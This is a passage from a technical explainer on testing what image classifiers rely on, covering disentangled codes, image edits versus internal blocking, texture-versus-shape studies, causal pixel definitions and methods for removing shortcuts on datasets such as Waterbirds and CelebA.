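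Even that result would show separation only for linear probes. R-LACE hides information only from linear probes, so the decoder, which is nonlinear, may still be able to use it. Anand and Xu didn't test any nonlinear classifiers on their halves.

With one number per half, the result is fixed in advance. The only direction in a one-dimensional space is the space itself, so the projection is

$$P = 1 - w^2 = 0, \qquad w = \pm 1.$$

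Each half is therefore zero for every picture, so a probe can do no better than chance. Anand and Xu give the same reason for the accuracies of 12% and 32%. But they also report that a probe on the whole code identified the digit 55% of the time, which is impossible if the code is always zero. The probe may have received the code before the projections, or the 55% may be a mistake.

### What the labels make possible

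R-LACE needs labels for the digit and colour of each training picture. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that some such help is unavoidable. As Kahana and Hoshen summarise the result, disentanglement without labels is impossible unless the model or its training has built-in assumptions, called inductive biases.

A small example shows why. Suppose that two independent factors, $g_1$ and $g_2$, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

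$$u = \frac{g_1 + g_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

$u$ and $v$ are also independent and have the same distribution as $g_1$ and $g_2$. A generator that starts from $u$ and $v$ can recover the original factors by adding and subtracting them, and then produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. But changing $u$ in that generator alters both factors. No amount of unlabelled data can show whether the real factors are $g_1$ and $g_2$ or $u$ and $v$.

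The theorem shows that two or more independent factors can always be mixed in infinitely many ways, so that every new variable depends on every original factor while the overall distribution stays the same. A method that uses only images therefore has no basis for choosing the separated factors over the mixed variables.

Labels for $g_1$ would distinguish the two codes, because the averages of both $u$ and $v$ change with $g_1$ in the mixed code, but only one of them does in the separated code. Anand and Xu supply labels for both factors, so the theorem doesn't rule out their method. Labeling just one factor also makes the task easier, according to Kahana and Hoshen. Sauer and Geiger instead use class labels, pretrained networks and the fixed rule for combining modules. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) assumes a known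 causal structure and proves that, under certain conditions, a model can recover the factors except for their order and scales.

Labels make it possible to recognise a separated code, but they don't guarantee that training will produce one. The divided autoencoder still mixed the factors even though it was trained with all the necessary labels.

### When colour and digit are correlated

Anand and Xu coloured their digits at random, so their data had no spurious correlation with which to test their claim that their representations guard against such correlations. Sauer and Geiger's coloured MNIST, by contrast, uses colour as a shortcut.

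The method would have trouble with correlated factors. Suppose the digits 0 to 2 are usually red, 3 to 5 are usually green, and 6 to 8 are usually blue, and each picture has its usual colour 90% of the time. Even if the digit half contained nothing but the digit, a classifier could use it to name the colour correctly 90% of the time. To reduce the classifier to guessing, an eraser would have to remove whatever distinguishes a 0 from a 3 or a 6. It could keep the difference between a 0 and a 1, because both are usually red, but the digit half would no longer identify the digit.

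Anand and Xu acknowledge that, for this reason, their method depends on the factors being independent. He and colleagues found the same conflict in concept erasure, and the same remedy may work here, which is to hide the colour only among pictures that share a digit. Another possible remedy is to break the correlation in the data, as Sauer and Geiger do by giving each module its own label.

A third possibility is to combine ordinary pictures with pictures in which an experimenter has deliberately set one factor. If the experimenter colours digits at random, colour and digit are independent in those pictures, even if they are related in the ordinary ones. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness Against Interventional Distribution Shift* uses such independence during training, for factors whose causal relationships are already known. The method can require the model's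 representations of the factors to be independent in pictures where the intervention made the factors independent, without requiring this in the ordinary pictures.

### Testing the halves by intervention

Correlation also complicates measurement. If most sevens in a collection are blue, comparing the codes of blue and red pictures partly compares sevens with other digits. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* by measuring how a representation changes when someone sets one factor and leaves the others alone. Their interventional robustness score also works for groups of numbers, so one could apply it to each half of Anand and Xu's code.

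For the digit half, the experimenter would take pictures of each digit and recolour them red, green and blue. Let $\bar z_i$ be the average code for digit $i$, $\bar z_{ic}$ the average code for digit $i$ in colour $c$, and $\bar z$ the average over everything. If $d$ measures distance, the score is

$$\mathrm{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{average over } i \text{ of } \max_c d(\bar z_i, \bar z_{ic})}{\max_{i,c} d(\bar z, \bar z_{ic})}.$$

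The numerator is the largest shift that recolouring causes for each digit, averaged over the digits. The denominator is the largest shift from the overall average when both factors can change. A score of 1 means that recolouring does not shift any digit's average code, and 0 means no robustness.

Suppose for simplicity that the digit half is a single number with an overall average of 0. Sevens average 4, but red sevens average 4.5 and blue sevens 3.5, so colour shifts the average by up to 0.5 from that of all sevens. If the largest shift is the same for every digit, and the combination of digit and colour farthest from 0 has an average of 5, the score is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9.

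The colour may still be readable from a code with a high robustness score. If red sevens all had codes very close to 4.5 and blue sevens very close to 3.5, a classifier could tell them apart perfectly. The robustness score measures how far the code moves, while a probe's accuracy measures how well the colour can be read from it, so the two tests complement each other. The score also can't be used alone when the code carries no information. With one number per half, Anand and Xu's code is always zero, so the score would be 0/0.

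Suter and colleagues found that part of a learned code can score well on information-based measures without being robust. They tested autoencoders on pictures whose factors were an object's shape, size, orientation and position. One number in a learned code followed the object's size almost perfectly and ranked in the top 18% and top 33% of all the learned numbers on two information-based measures. But it ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changing the object's position or orientation could shift it considerably.

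An experimenter can also estimate the score from existing labelled pictures if the factors do not cause one another and the pictures include the relevant combinations. For coloured digits, this means comparing colours separately for each digit. If the collection contains no red sevens, the experimenter has to make some to find out how the encoder responds to them.

Networks may handle such new combinations badly even if their representations seem well separated. *Lost in Latent Space*, by Montero, Bowers and colleagues, describes recent findings that generative models with highly disentangled representations fail on combinations of factors absent from their training data. Separate compartments for colour and digits would make blocking experiments easier to interpret, but wouldn't guarantee that the network could recognise a red seven if it had never seen one in training.

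## Do image edits and internal blocking agree?

Editing an image and blocking part of the network can give different answers about what a classifier uses. To find out whether a classifier uses grass to recognise cows, an experimenter could edit the grass out of the photographs, which tests whether the classifier depends on the cue. The experimenter could also block the unit that seems to carry the grass cue, which tests whether that unit matters.

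### Four possible results

| Removing the grass lowers the cow score? | Blocking the unit lowers it? | Simplest explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The classifier uses grass, at least partly through this unit | The unit carries some other useful cue |
| Yes | No | The classifier uses grass through other components | The unit carries grass, but other components duplicate it or compensate |
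| No | Yes | The unit carries some other cue | The edit left traces of grass, or the replacement value disturbed the network |
| No | No | The classifier doesn't use grass, and the unit doesn't matter | Another cue in the picture can stand in for grass, and another component for the unit |

To show that the unit carries the cue, the experimenter has to combine the edit and the block, even if each has already given a positive result on its own. In the invented example from the beginning, blocking unit A lowered the cow score by 3 points on pasture but only 0.1 on a beach. If unit A had carried the cow's shape instead, blocking it should have lowered the score by about 3 points on the beach too.

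An experimenter who runs only one of the two tests can't tell some of these rows apart. Muhumuza and Kalenzi, for example, blocked the head that attended to corner text in X-rays but never measured whether the text affected the diagnosis.

### Do convolutional networks prefer texture?

The best-known dispute about cues in image classifiers comes from two kinds of image edit. Robert Geirhos and colleagues used one of them, cue conflict, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They gave an object from one class the texture of another, for example a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks tended to label these images by texture, while people tended to label them by shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that machine recognition relies too much on texture and too little on the global shape of objects.

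In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out three problems with this experiment. The "texture" also contained colour and pieces of contour. It covered the background as well as the object, so the texture's class took up more of the picture. And the people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

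There is also a more basic problem. Cue conflict measures which cue wins when two cues disagree (preference), but not how much the classifier needs either of them (reliance). Suppose that two classifiers add up points from shape and texture, and that a label needs a certain number of points to beat all the others:

| | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Points from shape | 5 | 6 |
| Points from texture | 6 | 5 |
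| Points needed | 4 | 8 |
| Ordinary cat | 11, correct | 11, correct |
| Cat without texture | 5, correct | 6, wrong |
| Cat without shape | 6, correct | 5, wrong |
| Cat's shape with elephant's texture | Elephant ahead, 6 to 5 | Cat ahead, 6 to 5 |

When texture and shape conflict, classifier P classifies by texture and classifier Q by shape. A cue-conflict test would therefore suggest that P is the one with the texture problem, although only Q makes mistakes when texture is missing.

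### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on a cue by weakening it and leaving the others as intact as possible. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They smoothed away texture with a bilateral filter, which blurs fine detail but is designed to keep edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

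They tested 800 pictures from 16 everyday categories on twenty people and a range of networks. The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy under each edit as a share of accuracy on the original pictures:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
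| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, did far worse without local shape than without texture. Training the same architecture with a modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy it kept when local shape was disrupted, so this weakness isn't built into convolutional networks. But EfficientNet, another convolutional network, was very sensitive to local shape. CLIP's image encoder came closest to the human results.

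The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with global shape, and the standard ResNet-50 did keep 83% of its accuracy when global shape was disrupted. The studies disagree mainly about what the network uses instead. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the networks in the cue-conflict tests may have been following local shape, which the transferred textures also contained.

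The edits differ in strength, so 80% and 28% can't be read as the relative importance of texture and local shape. By the researchers' measures, on average, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter wouldn't solve this. A box blur left 19% of the texture but only 36% of the shape, so a fall in accuracy could have come from losing either. Comparing humans and networks under the same edit is safer, since both received the same pictures.

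The choice of pictures may matter too. Most were those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain several strong cues, so losing one may harm classification less than it would in an ordinary photograph.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they can reduce a cue but not eliminate it, because shape, texture and colour depend on one another. Their edits also add artefacts, such as the straight edges between shuffled pieces. Some of the pretrained networks may have performed better on the edited images because their training included similar distortions. The short viewing time may not reflect how people normally look at pictures.

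The researchers also suppressed two cues at once, the image version of a keep-only test. Networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and almost failed with only colour. This ranking depends on the task, so the claim that convolutional networks use texture is too general to be simply right or wrong. ResNet-50 relied more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images.

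### Edits that add a cue

Covering part of a photograph with a grey square removes what was there but also adds a grey square. Several such squares might make a network that can recognise crosswords more likely to predict one. Jain and colleagues, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), call this error missingness bias. It makes a region look important when the classifier is responding to the patch that covers it.

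A convolutional network can't easily avoid the problem, because its filters need a number at every position. With a vision transformer, Jain and colleagues can drop the patches they want to remove without choosing a replacement colour, and the attention heads divide their weights among the remaining patches.

Inpainting, which Żukowska and colleagues used for their corrupted zebra pictures, is another alternative to grey squares. The result looks more natural, but a generative model produces the new content and may produce the wrong thing. It fills a hole to match the surroundings, so if an experimenter cuts out one patch of a pasture, the model is likely to put grass back.

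Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, took precautions against such failures. To put a dog in front of a new background, they first had to erase another dog from the background photograph. They generated three inpainted versions of each background, ran an object detector on them, and kept the one with the least sign of an animal. If that version still seemed to contain one, they discarded it. Some other datasets did not need inpainting because the objects and backgrounds were available as separate layers.

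Each kind of edit has its own side effects:

| Edit | What it removes | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or average colour | Everything in the region | A flat patch with the outline of whatever it covers |
| Inpainting | The visible object or background | Invented content, possibly including the same cue |
| Another real background | The original background | The cues in the new background |
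| Dropping patches | Everything in those patches | A gap whose shape the other patches' positions reveal |

Masking is better when the experimenter must be sure that nothing in the region survives, and inpainting is better when the picture has to stay natural. If both edits have the same effect on the score, neither the mask's grey patch nor the content invented by inpainting is likely to fully explain it. Trying both zeros and means when blocking a component serves the same purpose.

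### Retraining after removal

Another response to unnatural pictures is to train a new network on them. Hooker and colleagues did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to compare methods that rank pixels by importance. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the pixels that a method ranks highest, trains a new network on the edited pictures and measures its accuracy. They repeated the training five times for each method and each amount of removal. The edited pictures are familiar to the new network, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained useful information.

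But the new network may not use the same cues as the old one. Suppose a classifier recognises cows entirely by the grass. A new network trained on the same pictures with the grass removed can learn the cow's shape and be just as accurate. The experiment would show that grass wasn't needed for the task, although the original classifier depended on it. The same objection applies to studies that remove a module before training.

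Redundant information makes this more likely. Hooker and colleagues note that if several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores, meaning that the blurriness of a map of important pixels can affect its score. ROAR is a reasonable way to test what information the pictures contain, but finding out what an existing classifier uses requires testing that classifier.

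### When is a pixel a cause?

Redundancy in a picture causes the same trouble as redundancy in a network. If a classifier can recognise a bus by either its front wheel or its rear wheel, hiding one wheel changes nothing, and each seems irrelevant. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, handle this by allowing the experimenter to hide other pixels first. In their definition, a pixel $p$ is a cause of the label if there is a set $P$ of other pixels such that:

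1. hiding $P$, or any part of it, doesn't change the label;
2. hiding $P$ and $p$ together does change it.

They call $P$ a witness, and it can be empty. If $k$ is the number of pixels in the smallest witness, the pixel's responsibility is

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

A pixel that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

To apply this to the bus, treat each wheel as a single pixel and compare a classifier that needs only one wheel with one that needs both:

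| Hidden | One wheel is enough | Both wheels are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bus | Bus |
| Front wheel | Bus | Another label |
| Rear wheel | Bus | Another label |
| Both wheels | Another label | Another label |

In the classifier that needs only one wheel, hiding the rear wheel alone doesn't change the label, but hiding the front wheel as well does. The rear wheel is therefore a witness for the front wheel, and the front wheel is a cause with a responsibility of 1/2. The same is true with the wheels swapped. In the classifier that needs both wheels, hiding either one changes the label, so the witness is empty and each wheel has a responsibility of 1. A patch of sky that never affects the label has a responsibility of 0 in both classifiers. Responsibility distinguishes the two classifiers, whereas Shapley values would give each wheel half the credit in both.

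Testing every set of pixels would take far too long, so Chockler and colleagues divide the picture into four regions, test combinations of them, and then subdivide the regions that matter. They repeat this with other random divisions and average the results.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) focuses on sufficiency. An explanation here is a set of pixels that is enough to keep the label when all other pixels are hidden, and from which no pixel can be removed. In one example, a ResNet-50 labels an image "bus" even though a person is standing in front of the middle of the bus. The area around the rear wheel is enough alone. Another explanation uses the front wheel but also needs a tiny piece of the rear wheel, so the two wheels are partly redundant but not interchangeable.

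The explanations in that study covered only 3% to 5% of a picture on average, so the network was classifying images that were almost entirely masked. A few pixels may be enough to produce the label in a masked image without being what the network mainly uses in the full photograph. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example in which a small set of pixels was enough for the label "washbasin", but with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture.

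Showing more of a picture can change its label. Kelly and Chockler found a small part of a ladybug photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "ladybug". When they restored a few more of the original pixels (they give both 10 and 20), the label changed to a young newt, although the model labelled the whole photograph "ladybug". This is why the definition of a causal pixel requires the label to stay the same whichever part of the witness is hidden, and not just when all of it is.

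An experimenter could apply the same definition to units, but the definition depends on the other pixels staying the same when one is hidden. Blocking a unit can change units in later layers, so the experimenter would have to hold those at their original values to separate redundancy from compensation.

### Do classifiers keep using a cue after it is removed?

Wang and Lu combine image edits with internal replacement. Their experiments don't show the claim in their subtitle, that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". The claim matters because if an edit could remove a cue from a picture without removing its influence, image edits would be a poor test of what a classifier uses.

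Wang and Lu's main experiments used two datasets with deliberate shortcuts. Waterbirds combines cut-out birds with backgrounds. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. UrbanCars combines city and country cars with a background and an additional object, each of which usually matches the car. Wang and Lu swapped each background for one of the opposite kind, or deleted the additional object, and left the bird or car unchanged.

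They kept a pair of pictures only if the edit lowered the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5, so removing the cue from the picture reduced its influence in every pair they analysed. This selection makes sense for studying how a cue affects the network, but the results can't show how often classifiers rely on backgrounds.

The "removal" in the subtitle happens inside the network. Wang and Lu ran the classifier on the original picture $x$ and stopped at layer $\ell$. At the positions where the cue had been, they replaced the activations with those from the edited picture $x'$, then let the network finish. If $z$ is the score of the original class and $z_\ell$ is the score after the replacement, their measure is

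$$W_\ell = \frac{z(x) - z_\ell}{z(x) - z(x')}.$$

Suppose the score is 9 for the original picture and 5 for the edited one. If replacing the activations at an early layer gives 5.4, $W_\ell$ is 0.9, and the replacement has undone most of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 8.6, $W_\ell$ is only 0.1.

The researchers define "lock-in" as this measure falling to 0.2 or below for three layers in a row. Lock-in happened in 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. They also measured the share of the difference between the two runs that remained at the cue's original positions. In most pairs, this share had fallen substantially before lock-in, which suggests that information about the cue had spread to other positions.

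One would expect this from networks designed to combine information from different parts of a picture. Replacing the activations at all positions, including the class token, would make the rest of the run identical to the run on the edited picture, so $W_\ell$ would be exactly 1 at every layer. The cue's influence can therefore always be undone, but replacing activations only where the cue entered is not always enough. Wang and Lu make this narrower claim in the body of the paper, and their evidence supports it, but the broader claim in the subtitle doesn't follow.

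In the vision transformer, $W_\ell$ has to be 0 after the last layer. The label is computed from the class token's final state, which the researchers never replaced, so replacing the image patches at that point can't affect it. The experiment does show how early the patches start to lose their influence on the label. Replacing only the class token at each layer would show whether the information had moved to that token.

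The result for ResNet-50 is more surprising. After its last block, the network only averages over positions and applies a linear layer to get the scores, so the positions' contributions add up. If replacing all the background positions after that block undoes less than a fifth of the background's effect, more than four fifths must come from positions that belong to the bird. This is possible because each position has by then received information from a large part of the picture, but it is a strong claim when the bird is small.

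Wang and Lu tested several other explanations. Replacing activations at random positions, or using a picture with a different background of the same kind, didn't produce the same pattern. Enlarging the replaced area delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it, as one would expect if the information also spreads beyond the enlarged area. In 2,312 pairs, the lock-in depths from two ways of choosing the new background had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the choice of background affects the exact depth but not the general pattern.

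They also trained a module to fill in cue-free activations without access to the edited picture. The remaining distance from the prediction for the edited picture averaged 15% of the original distance one layer before lock-in and 30% one layer after. Wang and Lu present this as independent support for the boundary, but the module changes the same positions as the original test. If the exact cue-free activations can't undo the effect from those positions, the module's estimates are unlikely to do much better.

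Swapping a background also replaces one cue with an opposing one. When a landbird is placed on water, the image loses the land that supported its label and gains water, which supports the waterbird label. Part of the fall in the score may come from the new cue, much as a resampled value can give later layers false information. Deleting the additional object from an UrbanCars image is a cleaner test because it restores the background behind the object and adds no opposing cue.

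## Can blocking parts remove a shortcut?

If a component carries a shortcut, blocking it should raise accuracy on pictures where the shortcut points to the wrong label and lower accuracy only slightly where the shortcut points to the right one. Correcting a classifier this way therefore also tests the causal claim that the component carries the shortcut. Many researchers run this test on Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds on backgrounds that usually match the kind of bird.

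### Worst-group accuracy

Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-50 that You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained in the ordinary way:

| Group | Training pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 35.7% |
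| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups, here 35.7% for landbirds over water. Guessing would be right half the time, so this network does worse than chance on that group. If the test pictures had the same mix of groups as the training pictures, average accuracy would be 94.0%, which would hide the problem.

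A simple model shows what blocking should do. Suppose the bird adds 3 points to the correct label, and the background adds 4 points to the label it usually goes with. The correct label then leads by 7 points when bird and background match, and trails by 1 point when they don't. With the background's contribution gone, it leads by 3 points in every group. Blocking other kinds of component would change the lead in different ways:

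| What the blocked component carries | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The background | falls | rises | rises | falls |
| The bird | falls | falls | falls | falls |
| A constant preference for "waterbird" | rises | rises | falls | falls |

Accuracy on all four groups is needed because worst-group accuracy alone doesn't always distinguish the first row from the last. In You and colleagues' network, any change that favoured "landbird" on every picture would improve accuracy on the worst group, at least until waterbirds on land became the new worst group. The background would still have as much influence as before.

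### Location heads in CLIP

CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, can classify the Waterbirds pictures without any training on them. It turns the picture and a caption for each label into vectors and picks the label whose caption vector is most similar to the picture's. Any shortcut it uses must come from the pictures and captions it was trained on.

CLIP's picture vector is a sum of contributions from its heads and MLPs, so its similarity to a caption also splits into one term per component (apart from some normalisation). Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing components' direct contributions with their means. In the Large model, doing this to all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing it to the attention layers also made little difference, except for the last four, so the 64 heads in those layers were left to examine.

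To find out what each head contributes, they used an algorithm called TEXTSPAN:

1. Collect the head's contribution to the picture vector for many pictures.
2. Take a large pool of short descriptions, written by ChatGPT, and turn each into a vector with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Choose the description whose match with the head's contributions varies most from picture to picture.
4. Subtract that description's direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, and repeat.

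If $c_k$ is the head's contribution on picture $k$ and $r_t$ is the vector for description $t$, step 3 selects

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \ \mathrm{Var}_k \, \langle c_k, r_t \rangle.$$

A person then reads the chosen descriptions and names the head. One head's list included "Cozy home interior", "Urban subway station" and "Tranquil boating on a lake", so the researchers called it a "locations" head. They gave other heads names such as "shapes", "colors" and "counting".

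Removing the heads associated with the background raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 48% to 73%. This is good evidence that the heads were named correctly, because the predicted improvement could easily have failed to appear. When an experimenter removes terms from the final sum, there are no later layers that could compensate. But the corrected model was still wrong on more than a quarter of the worst group. Some of the background's influence may reach the output through other components, or some of those birds may be hard to recognise.

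Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debiasing CLIP* that naming heads by hand takes a lot of work and often produces inconclusive lists. Their method, which needs no names, uses only pictures whose bird and background don't match. It compares the heads that matter most when CLIP gets these pictures wrong with the heads that matter most when it gets them right. Heads that stand out in the wrong answers should carry information about the background, and heads that stand out in the right answers should carry information about the bird.

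Yeo and colleagues replaced the outputs of the first kind of head with their means, and found that zeros worked equally well. They also strengthened the second kind of head, using directions from GPT-4o's descriptions of how the two kinds of bird differ. They report a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy compared with other methods that need no training. Part of that gain may come from the strengthening, so it doesn't measure the effect of blocking alone. The method also chooses heads based on the errors it is meant to fix, so it could select a head that pushed CLIP towards the wrong bird for a reason unrelated to the background. Removing that head would still help.

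### Misleading words

A word written on a picture is a convenient shortcut to study, because an experimenter can add it or leave it out. Żukowska and colleagues reduced its influence on CLIP by intervening on a circuit of connections. In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe and colleagues (2025) blocked whole attention heads instead. They found heads in the later half of the model that pass information about written text to the class token. Blocking these heads improved accuracy by up to about 20% on pictures with misleading words and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary pictures, as one would expect if the heads carry information about text and little else that the task needs.

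In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues (2025) suppressed features found by sparse autoencoders. Only about 10% to 15% of the features and neurons they examined could be used to steer the model's output. Still, suppressing selected features improved results on Waterbirds, on images containing misleading words, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. Suppression worked best in the middle layers.

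### Editing a single weight

In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) corrected classifiers by changing one connection into the last layer. To find it, they copied the network, gave the copy a new last layer, and trained only that layer to recognise the shortcut cue, such as a water background. They scored each connection in the copy by how strongly the cue activated it, how sensitive the loss was to it, and how specific it was to that cue. They then edited the matching connection in the original network.

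If $w$ is the list of weights leading to a label and $w_j$ is the chosen one, the full edit replaces it with

$$f(w_j) = -\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}.$$

The new weight has the opposite sign. In practice the full edit is too strong, so the method moves only a fraction $r$ of the way:

$$w_j^{\text{new}} = r\, f(w_j) + (1-r)\, w_j.$$

Blocking the connection would mean setting the weight to zero, which happens when

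$$r = \frac{w_j^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + 1}.$$

For example, if $w_j$ is 0.1 and the squares of the other weights add up to 0.5, the weight reaches zero at $r = 0.7\%$. Hakemi and colleagues give 13 as the best rate for Waterbirds, presumably meaning 13%. At that rate, the weight in the example would go from 0.1 to −1.86. To avoid falling below zero, the weight would have to start at 0.36 or more, which would be unusually large for one of the roughly 2,000 inputs to a ResNet-50's last layer. The edit therefore probably made the weight negative, so that the connection pushes the prediction in the opposite direction instead of just being blocked.

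A successful edit shows that the chosen unit responds to the background reliably enough that changing its weight can cancel the background's influence, but it doesn't show that the influence mainly passed through that unit. Suppose ten units each output 1 when there is water, and each adds 0.2 points to the "waterbird" score. Blocking one of them reduces the effect of the water only from 2 points to 1.8. Changing that unit's weight from 0.2 to −1.8 cancels the effect completely, although the unit contributed only a tenth of it.

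As a repair, the edit works well. The table compares it with retraining the whole last layer by a method called DFR. MetaShift here contains cats and dogs photographed with different objects in training and testing:

| Dataset | Worst group before | After editing one weight | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% | 88.3% |
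| MetaShift | 62.1% | 78.3% | 72.8% |

Average accuracy fell on two of the datasets. The gaps that Hakemi and colleagues report between average and worst-group accuracy imply a drop from 99.7% to 95.1% on Waterbirds and from 95.9% to 90.3% on CelebA. On MetaShift the average rose from 72.9% to 78.4%, so the edit did more there than trade one group's accuracy for another's. A vision transformer trained on Waterbirds also improved, from 89.3% to 93.6% on the worst group, and lost only 0.6 points on average.

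The method doesn't need training pictures labelled by group, but someone still has to choose $r$. Hakemi and colleagues recommend stopping when a different group becomes the worst, but detecting that requires pictures with known groups. On MetaShift, going too far made cats the worst group instead of dogs, and going even further ruined the classifier.

The edit also depends on the model having a connection that it uses mainly for that cue. In a test with handwritten digits sorted into odd and even, Hakemi and colleagues could remove every digit except 3 from its class. They suggest that 3 has no high-level features of its own because it shares them with 8.

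### Neurons that affect the exceptions

You et al. suggest instead that a network uses all its units to learn most Waterbirds images but memorises the exceptions in a few "critical neurons". In their ResNet-50, a neuron is a whole channel. They looked for the channels with the largest weights, or with the largest gradients on a given group, and set one to three of them to zero.

Accuracy on the training pictures changed by up to 12.0 percentage points in the two mismatched groups, but by at most 2.2 points in the matched groups. In the mismatched groups, accuracy on new pictures barely changed. For example, zeroing the three channels with the largest weights changed accuracy on waterbirds over land by 10.7 points for training pictures but only 0.3 points for new ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign of memorisation, since losing a memorised picture wouldn't affect accuracy on new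 ones.

The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so 10.7 points amounts to six pictures. The network's predictions on the matched groups are also much harder to change, because it gets about 97% of them right, probably by a wide margin. Any small disturbance can change the predicted label of a picture near the boundary between two labels. A double dissociation is meant to solve this problem of unequal fragility.

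"Memorising" also seems the wrong word, because the network was right on only 47.8% of its training pictures of landbirds on water. A network that had memorised them would get nearly all of them right.

So blocking these channels didn't correct the shortcut. You and colleagues report an improvement from further training. At the start of each epoch, they copy the network and mask the 0.01% of the copy's neurons with the largest weights or gradients. They then train the network to produce features similar to the masked copy's while still predicting the right labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9% for ResNet-50, and from 52.7% to 76.5% for a small vision transformer. The gains on CelebA were about 10 points.

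(The 64.0% is higher than the 35.7% in the first table because it comes from a different run, for which the researchers kept the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation pictures.)

These gains depend a lot on the training schedule. With 10 epochs of further training instead of 20, worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, below where it started. Starting the further training at epoch 30 instead of 40 gave only 65.9%. Showing that the critical neurons are responsible for the improvement would require repeating the procedure with the same number of random neurons masked in the copy. If random neurons worked equally well, the benefit would come from the extra training rather than the choice of neurons.

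### Weakening regions of the feature map

Some shortcuts are hard for people to see. A network can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and may use it to predict a disease if sex and the disease are correlated in its training data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, a method meant to find where in the image such a shortcut lies.

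OSCAR compares the suspect classifier with two others: one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute, such as sex. For each model it ranks the regions of every picture by importance and takes each region's median rank. It then uses the balanced model's ranks to predict those of the other two, and keeps what is left over. If $e_r$ and $e'_r$ are the standardised leftovers for region $r$ in the suspect classifier and the attribute model, the region's score is

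$$\mathrm{RCS}(r) = e_r\, e'_r.$$

A high score means that both models differ from the balanced model in the same direction. This usually suggests a shortcut, but a region that both models use less than the balanced model does also scores highly, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

To correct the classifier, Achara and colleagues made a mask from these scores and applied it to the last feature map, just before the network averages over positions. The mask weakens regions that resemble the attribute model's and strengthens regions that resemble the balanced model's. They tuned its two strengths on three quarters of the test pictures and measured accuracy on the rest. As a control, they moved the mask's values to other places at random:

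| Pictures and network | Worst group before | With the mask | With shuffled masks (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1 ± 19.8% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1 ± 10.9% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2 ± 15.0% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1 ± 11.5% |

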